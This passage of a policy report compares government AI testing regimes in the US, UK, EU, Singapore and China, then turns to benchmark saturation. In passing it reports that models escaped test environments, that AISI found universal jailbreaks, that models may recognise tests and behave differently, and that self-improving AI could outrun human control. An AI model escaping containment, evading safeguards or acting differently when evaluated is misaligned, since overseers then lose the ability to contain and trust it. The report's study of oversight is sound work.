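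Clause (b) sets up the voluntary part. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, although news reports often say they end at public release. The order sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and the public's, so a developer could release a model to both on the same day and leave the partners no time to prepare. The order also says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with cyber defence, including access to covered models where appropriate. In Rosen and O'Brien's article, their colleague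 Jam Kraprayoon doubts that access alone would help a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team.

Thirty days, the maximum length of a review, is also short for the testing. UK AISI's early estimates suggest that if a model had made a large jump in capability, the review would end just as experts began several weeks of probing it. Rosen and O'Brien note that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, defended the shorter period, arguing that companies could comply without delaying their releases. He may well be right, and a 90-day period would have produced no tests if every company had refused it.

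Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But days after the order, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, a newly released model, in response to a separate government directive. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called it the first known case of the US government telling a leading company to shut off a model because it considered the model unsafe for the public.

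Officials were worried that users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new threshold could not have settled the matter, because a benchmark of cyber capability does not measure safeguards and section 3 does not cover biological weapons. The episode probably also made the programme seem less voluntary to other companies, which now had to consider what the government might do to them if they stayed out. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions would affect companies' compliance with the order.

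### What CAISI stopped publishing

In the same month, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its findings about models. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would still test models and share the results within government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

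Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The centre continued to publish some work after the June instruction, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that it "has stopped publishing its research". The publications NIST lists from after the instruction include assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on uplift studies.

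The three assessments are of Chinese open-weight models, but the GLM-5.2 assessment also includes cyber scores for two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, for comparison. CAISI published those scores a month after officials told it to stop. Either the instruction had exceptions or someone relaxed it, but outsiders cannot tell which because the administration has not published it.

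The clearest loss is information about censorship. Khanna cites reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include findings on how the models manipulate content, although the Action Plan called for this research. The public is probably also losing pre-release reports on American models, though nobody can measure this loss. CAISI rarely published these even before June, and it now has a standing reason not to write any for the public.

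Its independence has also come into question. The Associated Press reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its allocation is $10 million a year. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much, which is also roughly what IFP thinks CAISI would need to do all its assigned work.

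### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the deadline had been met but would not say what the framework contained. The next day, White House staff briefed selected companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret, so the White House chose to keep it private.

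Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", without clearly defining either term. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release.

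The Congressional Research Service had warned that collecting sensitive information about models in federal systems would attract attackers. Strict access makes theft less likely, but it also limits how many people can test the model in 30 days. Mahmood found that a shortage of secure computing was already delaying federal AI projects, and testers who need the same machines could lose days waiting for them. Late versions of a model are closer to what the public will use, but by then the developer has little time to fix what the testers find.

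The term "state-of-the-art" could cause more trouble than the issues above. The order asked for an absolute threshold, a level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a concern, but whether a model is state of the art depends on how capable other models are. If a smaller company matches Claude Mythos Preview in 2027, when the leading companies are well ahead, its model might fall outside the framework even though it could do as much harm to an unprepared hospital as Mythos Preview could have done in April 2026.

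Excluding open-weight models seems odd for a similar reason, since early testing matters most for models that cannot be recalled once released. The exclusion is partly defensible because leading open-weight models trail closed ones by some months in cyber capabilities, so a government that tests the leading closed models will usually know about a dangerous ability before an open model has it. The most capable open-weight models are also Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to lend them to the NSA. But an American company could still publish an open-weight model that is unexpectedly good at cyberattacks, and in that case the 30 days would be very useful. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models.

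Smaller developers had the most reason to complain. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A company without this information cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, and cannot plan the release around a review.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework's documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office still declined to hand over key documents.

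### The accord and its auditors

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a separate agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

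The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
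| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have a start date but no deadline. Each company also hires its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could spend January helping to write those standards, but it would then be judging some of its own work.

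The audits will probably add little to what the government knows about capabilities. The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The controls respond to the summer's escapes from test environments, and they concern what models tend to do and how well companies contain them. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models properly without learning whether one of them can plan a biological attack.

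Under the accord, each company will still choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had argued that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding, which would let officials specify who appoints the auditors and when they report.

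### Secrecy for and against

The government has good reasons to classify a test of AI models' cyberattack capabilities. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes the order's secrecy but accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. The best tasks may come from intelligence, and publishing one could reveal how the NSA learned what a foreign service is attempting. Keeping the tasks secret also keeps them out of training data.

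These arguments justify hiding the tasks, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding how the government runs the test, where many mistakes happen. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 40 independent tasks, and a model becomes "covered" if it completes 20 of them (both numbers are invented). A model that succeeds on 45% of such tasks in general would still reach 20 about 32% of the time, and one that succeeds on 55% would fall short about 21% of the time. A statistician could point out, without seeing any of the tasks, that 40 are too few. Outside experts could also say whether the token budget was too small and whether testers had tried hard enough to get a model's best performance.

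The UK publishes this kind of information about its hardest cyber range, including the number of attempts and successes and the cost, without publishing a route through the network. CAISI did the same when it assessed GLM-5.2. The NSA may not be able to publish as much, because its tests may reveal more, but these examples make it hard to argue that everything about a cyber test must be secret.

Hickok also worries about who can hold the NSA to account. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Developers' staff and many of the people who defend American infrastructure may not learn the results if they lack security clearances. By comparison, the government publishes at least some of its criteria for approving drugs and testing cars, and courts and independent experts can review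 its records.

Allies face the same difficulty. A hospital system in another country might reasonably rely on a published American test, but Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI models for them. Those governments would have to take an intelligence agency's word about products its own country is eager to sell.

On 3 December the White House repeated the government's view, based on a secret assessment, that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but the statement gave no evidence for it.

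Another possibility is that the government has little to hide. Semafor's *Reed's view* suggested in August that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the science of testing these models is still at an early stage. If so, secrecy does more harm than it would for a mature test, since a new method has more mistakes for outsiders to find.

### Checking the NSA's work

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check a secret test without publishing it. In its interpretation, the order lets the NSA director set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors.

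These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and many have worked with the agencies building the benchmark. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The centres would check the evaluations, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar process for cloud computing services, which outside assessors examine before agencies approve them.

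This would be better than having no check. An assessor could expose careless testing by re-running the benchmark and getting different results, and it could read the tasks, which a statistician outside government could not. But the centres, though independent of the developers, would not be independent of the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the centres, and a centre that relies on the department for most of its income may hesitate to tell it that it is wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by having the assessors also report to its intelligence committees, but their assessments would still be secret, so the public would have to take them on trust.

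The assessment would also use up part of the 30 days if it covered each model. Checking the method once or twice a year instead would not delay any releases, but it would be slower to catch a mistake about a particular model.

The same proposal would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing them should be easier to accept, because a list of qualifications reveals nothing about how to attack a network. A rural hospital could find out whether it qualifies and, if not, what it must fix. Published criteria would also make it harder for officials to give early access to the most powerful models as a favour.

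### A threshold for cyber alone

Starting with cyber was sensible because machines can score most cyber tasks in hours, defenders can respond quickly to a warning by patching software, and Mythos had just shown that the danger was real. A threshold for biological weapons would rest on weaker evidence, because written tests overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory. The government might set it far too low and flag every new model, or too high and miss a dangerous one.

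But a threshold, unlike a measurement alone, commits officials in advance and gives developers a reason to submit models. Biology has no public equivalent of either. Under section 3, a model with modest cyber skills and exceptional knowledge of pathogens would not be a covered model. A model's abilities often differ this way across domains, as CAISI's own evaluations of Chinese models showed, so the cyber threshold cannot substitute for thresholds in other domains. In Rosen and O'Brien's article, Theo Bearman recommends adding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities to the designation, along with the ability to speed up AI research.

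That last ability exposes another gap. Companies often use their best models internally for months, partly to build the next ones, and may never release some of them. The order's access period counts back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider such models too. They could matter to the government even if they are never released, because someone could steal them or they could escape during testing.

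Agencies tend to put money and staff into their formal duties. The order provides no new funding, so they must pay for the cyber benchmark from existing budgets. If a senior official has a deadline for cyber and none for biology, the few available AI specialists will probably work on cyber. The government could limit this imbalance by giving other domains their own thresholds and keeping the 2024 division of labour, with the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear tests and CAISI for the unclassified parts of chemistry and biology.

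The biological threshold would be the hardest to write. CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, could help officials decide how much assistance to a novice is too much. But uplift trials are too slow for a 30-day review, so officials would have to base the threshold on a faster test and run occasional trials to check that the test still predicts what people can do with a model's help.

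## The United Kingdom, the European Union and the international network

The American programme and Britain's institute both rely on companies' consent, but the American programme increasingly keeps its findings private, while Britain's institute publishes more and reports to the centre of government. The European Union has gone furthest in law, because it can order a company to hand over a model. Smaller countries lack Britain's contacts and the EU's market, and mostly depend on tests that others built.

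### An institute that runs on goodwill

UK AISI tests unreleased models with the permission of their developers, who find out about flaws in their safeguards in return. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's then director, says that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on their biological safeguards uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's refusals on almost any request). A company would much rather hear about these from a friendly government than from an attacker. The UK government also has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with the institute. A research partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications.

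Taxpayers fund the institute, so no developer can cut its budget. But it needs access to every developer's next model, and it writes papers with some of the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to be tactful. Its Frontier AI Trends Report did not name the models it plotted, which may have been one of the conditions of access, although the institute's more recent cyber results do name models.

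The institute's budget is £80 million a year, according to a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She compared this with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, about 25,000 times as much. The comparison is a bit unfair, since most of the £2 trillion pays for things like chips and data centres. It is more useful to ask whether £80 million buys enough skilled people. The institute has said it has more than a hundred technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

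The autumn Budget added £500 million for testing advanced models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of this will go to testing. A tenth of it, spread over several years, would be a useful increase for the institute, though spending most of the money on securing hospitals might be better.

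In July 2026, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The move puts the institute closer to people who can act on its test results. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI, so the institute now shares a department with officials who would find some of its results inconvenient.

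### Seventeen days without new models

The weakness of relying on goodwill became obvious in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

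A seventeen-day hold is longer than the institute's first automated screen of a model should take, so it could use up all the time available before a release. British hospitals and extortion gangs would then get the model on the same day, with no British warning beforehand. The American review would be a poor substitute because little of it is public.

The request came from the companies' own government. The institute's approach depends on good relations with developers, and it still had them, but they were not enough to protect it.

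### The letter of 29 November

The best recent example of the institute's findings reaching the head of government is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from the institute's directors dated Sunday 29 November 2026. The next day Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee and had it published.

Its main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors' view that this "has come a lot closer in recent months", because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control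 them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

On the day he released the letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and said he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Few testing bodies can get a warning into a head of government's speech within a day, as the institute did.

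It is much less clear that the letter caused any of this. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had taken services offline the previous week. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers. Designing a Cabinet committee also probably takes a government more than a day.

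The letter also differs from a test score, because the passages that Burnham and the press quoted are expert judgements about where several trends are heading, and no threshold for government action had been set in advance. That was reasonable, because nobody has a test for whether AI progress is about to escape human control, and waiting for one would mean saying nothing. But a Prime Minister can publish a letter like this when it supports a diplomatic campaign and withhold a less convenient one. Publishing results on a fixed schedule would make such selective release harder.

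### Should testing be compulsory?

Twelve days before the letter's release, a cross-party committee of MPs had argued that the voluntary system is too unreliable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs list ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and of any power to stop a release.

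Metreweli added her support in a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December. Arab News' *British spy chief warns of AI’s ‘catastrophic risks’ and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reported the speech as a call for global cooperation. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicines.

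Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, responded for the government the following day. He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, since companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. He argued that Britain would then lack the technology it needs to defend itself. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same interview.

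The strength of this objection depends on what the law would require. Reynolds was partly arguing against legislation to slow AI development, which is not what the MPs mean by a power of access. A law requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model would be the riskiest kind. It would also be hard to administer, because AI has nothing like the agreed trials and standards of proof that medicines regulators rely on. A law that only required companies to give the institute access to any model they sell in Britain would be a small burden, and they would have little reason to leave a rich market to avoid it.

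Companies do sometimes carry out this threat. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. But the large American developers have generally kept selling their models there under the AI Act. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, though, so a company might accept EU rules that it would refuse from Britain.

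A British access law would not have fully solved September's problem. An American company given opposite instructions by the White House and London would probably have obeyed the White House, and Britain's only remedy would have been a fine or a ban on sales. But a law could make refusal visible and costly, which might discourage the White House from giving such an instruction.

The government's position is less settled than Reynolds made it sound. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Under this clause, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies in any country and to test their platforms. Smith was writing a critical comment piece, so "very broad" may be the worst reading of the clause. Still, the AI minister had said earlier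 that month that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers may want a reserve power in case the international talks fail, without having to promise to use it.

The AI Security Institute has stayed out of the argument. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to help industry develop standards. The institute needs developers to keep giving it access to their models, so it could hardly take a different position.

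### The EU's power to demand a model

Article 92 of the AI Act empowers the EU AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on the developer's voluntary cooperation. The Office can do so when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that is serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US Senate bill.

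The Office normally starts by requesting information, and it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards. It can then request access to the model, including its source code, through the kind of connection software developers use or by other technical means. The Office must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

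The EU's rules are also clearer than those in Britain or the United States about what happens after a bad result. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would do little about an open-weight model.

The Act's obligations for developers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the power to evaluate and the fines that support it took effect a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Office has used the power. Article 92 does not require it to announce an evaluation, and in early December 2026 the power had been in force for only four months, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence either way.

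The power is also less useful for early warning than it sounds, because it does not give the Office a routine look at every model before release, which UK AISI usually gets by asking. It works better as a threat that makes companies answer the Office's questions properly. Companies are responsible for most of the measuring in the European system. A code of practice explains how they can meet the Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Most large Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the code requires companies' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the model's ability, not a fault in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (somebody else can get the same result).

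The Office needs its own tests to check the companies' work, and it buys them from contractors through the €9.08 million tender. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, including members of a scientific panel that can alert it to new risks. Using outside experts makes sense because the Office's staff, which the Commission put at a little over 125 people in 2025, also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the Act. But the three-year contract on weapons risks will outlast several generations of models. Organisations skilled enough to win such contracts often do paid testing for developers too, so the Office has to check for conflicts of interest that permanent staff would mostly avoid.

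Unlike UK AISI, the Office does not depend on developers' goodwill, but politics can still constrain it. It is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and would not leave a decision to withdraw a leading American model to the people who tested it.

### What the network has tested together

The international network has no binding authority. Its members compare methods by running the same tests on the same models. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without making things up, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the results.

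A later exercise tested whether two open-weight models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. Members translated thousands of prompts and compared a language model's marking with that of human reviewers. The comparison was needed because an automatic marker may itself be worse in Telugu than in English. Another exercise, in 2025, tested agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyberattacks.

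These exercises were meant to improve methods, so they provide little evidence about which models are dangerous. They also used models that anybody could download, which avoided the hardest problem of whether a developer would let ten governments test an unreleased one. They are useful in practice because they expose disagreements early. For example, two ministries that had each seen only one of GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores from July 2026 could waste a lot of time arguing about progress when the model had not improved.

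### The network's guide, step by step

The network's July 2026 best-practice guide to automated evaluation covers only tests that already exist. It excludes agent tasks, safeguard tests, uplift studies, propensity tests and the interpretation of results. Governments that want warning of danger need most of these, so the guide covers only a first screen that takes few resources and leaves the rest to other documents.

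An evaluator starts by writing down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure. If the ability has several components, the evaluator should measure them separately. The purpose also affects the choice of score. For example, a firm choosing software to sort job applications may care most about not missing good candidates or about filtering out bad ones, and a single accuracy figure would not show how well the software does each.

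Next, the evaluator surveys the public benchmarks and checks the promising ones by hand. They read some of the questions and look at how the answers are marked, whether the difficulty suits the models being tested, and whether there are human scores for comparison.

The next step is elicitation, where the guide's most specific advice is to split the questions into three sets. Two to five questions are for informal experiments, and about 70–80% are for tuning the instructions and settings. The remaining 20–30% are for the final score, and the evaluator must not look at them while tuning. The guide calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

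This protects against inflated scores, but it leaves far fewer questions for the final score. A benchmark of 100 questions would have only about 25 left, and a result of 50% would then have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Even with DualChem's 600 questions, the margin would double from about four points to about eight. According to the guide, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of each set matters more. With a large benchmark, an evaluator should probably tune on a hundred or so questions and save the rest.

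The guide sensibly advises that comparisons between models should always use the same marking, but that the prompts need not be identical, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, each should get a prompt that works for it.

The evaluator first runs a small batch of the test to catch faults before spending much money. They should keep the full logs, the code and the settings, and record the model version and whether safeguards were on. The host also matters, because different companies can serve the same open-weight model with different limits or in a compressed form, and one country may test a slightly worse copy than its neighbour. Comparing a few early results with published scores will catch the larger discrepancies.

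The final report should include the uncertainty of each score and any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, since this may change its behaviour. The guide warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a good way of measuring this.

The guide explicitly leaves open which of these steps an evaluator short of money should do first, and whether cheaper versions of the tests count as good practice. For a small country, whose institute might have only five staff, this is the guide's most important gap.

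### What smaller states can and cannot share

Software is the easiest thing to share. UK AISI's free testing platform, Inspect, includes many public benchmarks, and several national institutes use it, including the one in the United States. A country that adopts it saves months of engineering, and its results are easier to compare with others'. Members of the network can also share translated questions, marking guides and the logs of past runs.

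Other material is much harder to pass around:

- Classified tests, because they can expose intelligence sources.
- Secret question sets, because each new holder is another chance of a leak.
- Unreleased models, because a developer that lends a model to one institute has not agreed to lend it to nine others.

A country that holds such a test can run it for an ally and send back only the score. Burnham's offer to open the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries could work this way. The ally would have to trust a score it cannot check, which is easier if the two countries have already run public tests together and got matching results.

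A country has to build some tests itself. The UK will not build a replica of another country's hospital network, with its particular records software and its alarms in the local language. But that country's health ministry could borrow the basic design of a British cyber range and pay its own engineers to replace the parts that differ.

### Singapore and China

Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. The institute has no power to obtain models, but it has contributed shared methods, especially in the joint exercises on languages and agents. A separate Singaporean foundation maintains Moonshot, a testing platform that the network's guide recommends alongside Inspect. The country's media and technology regulator publishes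 a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

That emphasis on applications suits a country that buys far more AI than it builds. A bank in Singapore doesn't need anyone's permission to test whether its chatbot will leak a customer's details. Testing applications gives little warning, however, of what the most capable unreleased models can do. Testing open-weight models partly fills this gap. Japan's institute, for example, measured GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, but by then anyone could download the model.

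China requires testing before release, though mostly of the content models produce. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. This pass mark is backed by law, and neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent. However, it measures only whether a model avoids forbidden content, so a model that is very good at hacking hospital computer systems could still pass easily.

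Chinese state-backed researchers have also done some work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. It used a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk, and found that no model had crossed a red line. Those models are long out of date. The design is similar enough to Western thresholds that the two sides could compare findings. However, the laboratory also trains its own models, so it was partly evaluating its own work. It is not clear what Chinese officials would have done if a model had crossed a red line.

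The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as the counterpart to the Western institutes. It links existing universities and laboratories and does not belong to the international network. The countries whose companies build nearly all the leading models therefore have no regular forum for checking each other's tests.

### The designs compared

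| | Power to obtain models | Money and staff | Independence from developers | Publication | From result to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None; voluntary agreements | About $10 million a year for CAISI | Public money, but needs companies' consent | Some assessments, mainly of Chinese models; cyber benchmark classified | NSA can label a model "covered"; the developer may then choose early access for defenders |
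| United Kingdom | None; ministers reject a law for Britain alone | £80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Public money, but needs companies' consent | Trends and many named cyber results | Direct advice to the Prime Minister; no published threshold |
| European Union | Yes, since August 2026, with fines | Just over 125 staff for all the Office's work (2025); €9.08 million tender for tests | Can compel access; contractors may have conflicts | No duty to announce an evaluation | Commission can require changes, restrict a model or withdraw it |
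| Singapore | None | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | University institute; can use open-weight models | Methods and joint exercises | Mostly guidance for firms that use AI |
| China | Compulsory assessment of public services, mainly of content | No clear public total | Companies test themselves for the regulator; a state-backed laboratory also builds models | Standards and some capability research | Failing the content assessment can block a launch; no clear rule for dangerous capabilities |

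## Keeping evaluations current

Capability tests go out of date, so even a government with money, legal powers and cooperative developers can learn very little from them. Models become too capable for the tasks or learn the answers in training, testers' methods fall behind, and officials keep using thresholds that made sense two years earlier. A government that wants to track AI over several years has to keep replacing its tests, and the cost depends mostly on how quickly they go out of date.

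### How long benchmarks last

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen very quickly. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and then too easy for the two Astra models, and no model had a success rate in between.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks, many of them taken from developers' reports on new models. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, divided by the gap's standard error. The index is near 0 when the top models' scores clearly differ and near 1 when the scores are too close to tell the models apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high.

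Saturation depended less on a benchmark's age than one might expect. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks is more worrying, because it means many tests stop separating the best models within two years.

The exact count, however, depends heavily on how the error is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 85%, their method gives an index of 0.79, so the test counts as highly saturated. The ordinary formula gives about 0.01, and the five-point gap is statistically significant. When the researchers switched to the ordinary formula, only 18% of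 the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the ranking barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which tests last longer than about how many are saturated. It also looked at the benchmarks at only one point in time, so it cannot give a typical lifespan in months.

Among tests of similar age, larger ones and those written by experts were less saturated. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Nor did keeping the test private, but the sample had only four private benchmarks. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if none of the private tests had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. This is too little evidence to justify a government giving up private tests.

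Evaluators can make a test last longer by starting with harder tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a test useless if they already score 80%. CAISI's scale allows a rough estimate of how much longer a harder test would last. GPT-5.5 was 460 points and about eight months ahead of DeepSeek V4, so the leading models gain roughly 58 points a month. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If all of a test's items were equally hard, the best score would reach 95% after the following times.

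| Best score at launch | Months until it reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 1% | 23 |
| 0.1% | 30 |

Real tests mix easy and hard items, so they would last somewhat longer. But the extra months at the bottom of the table are of little use. A test that starts at 0.1% takes about a year to reach 5%, and for much of that year nearly every model would score zero on a hundred items, whether or not it was improving. A ministry that wants early warning needs to include some tasks that models can already do.

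### A test with a 16-hour task

The same calculation is easier with time horizons. Suppose a new test takes nine months to build, and its hardest task takes a skilled person 16 hours. If the best model's time horizon is one hour when work on the test begins, that horizon has to double four times to reach 16 hours.

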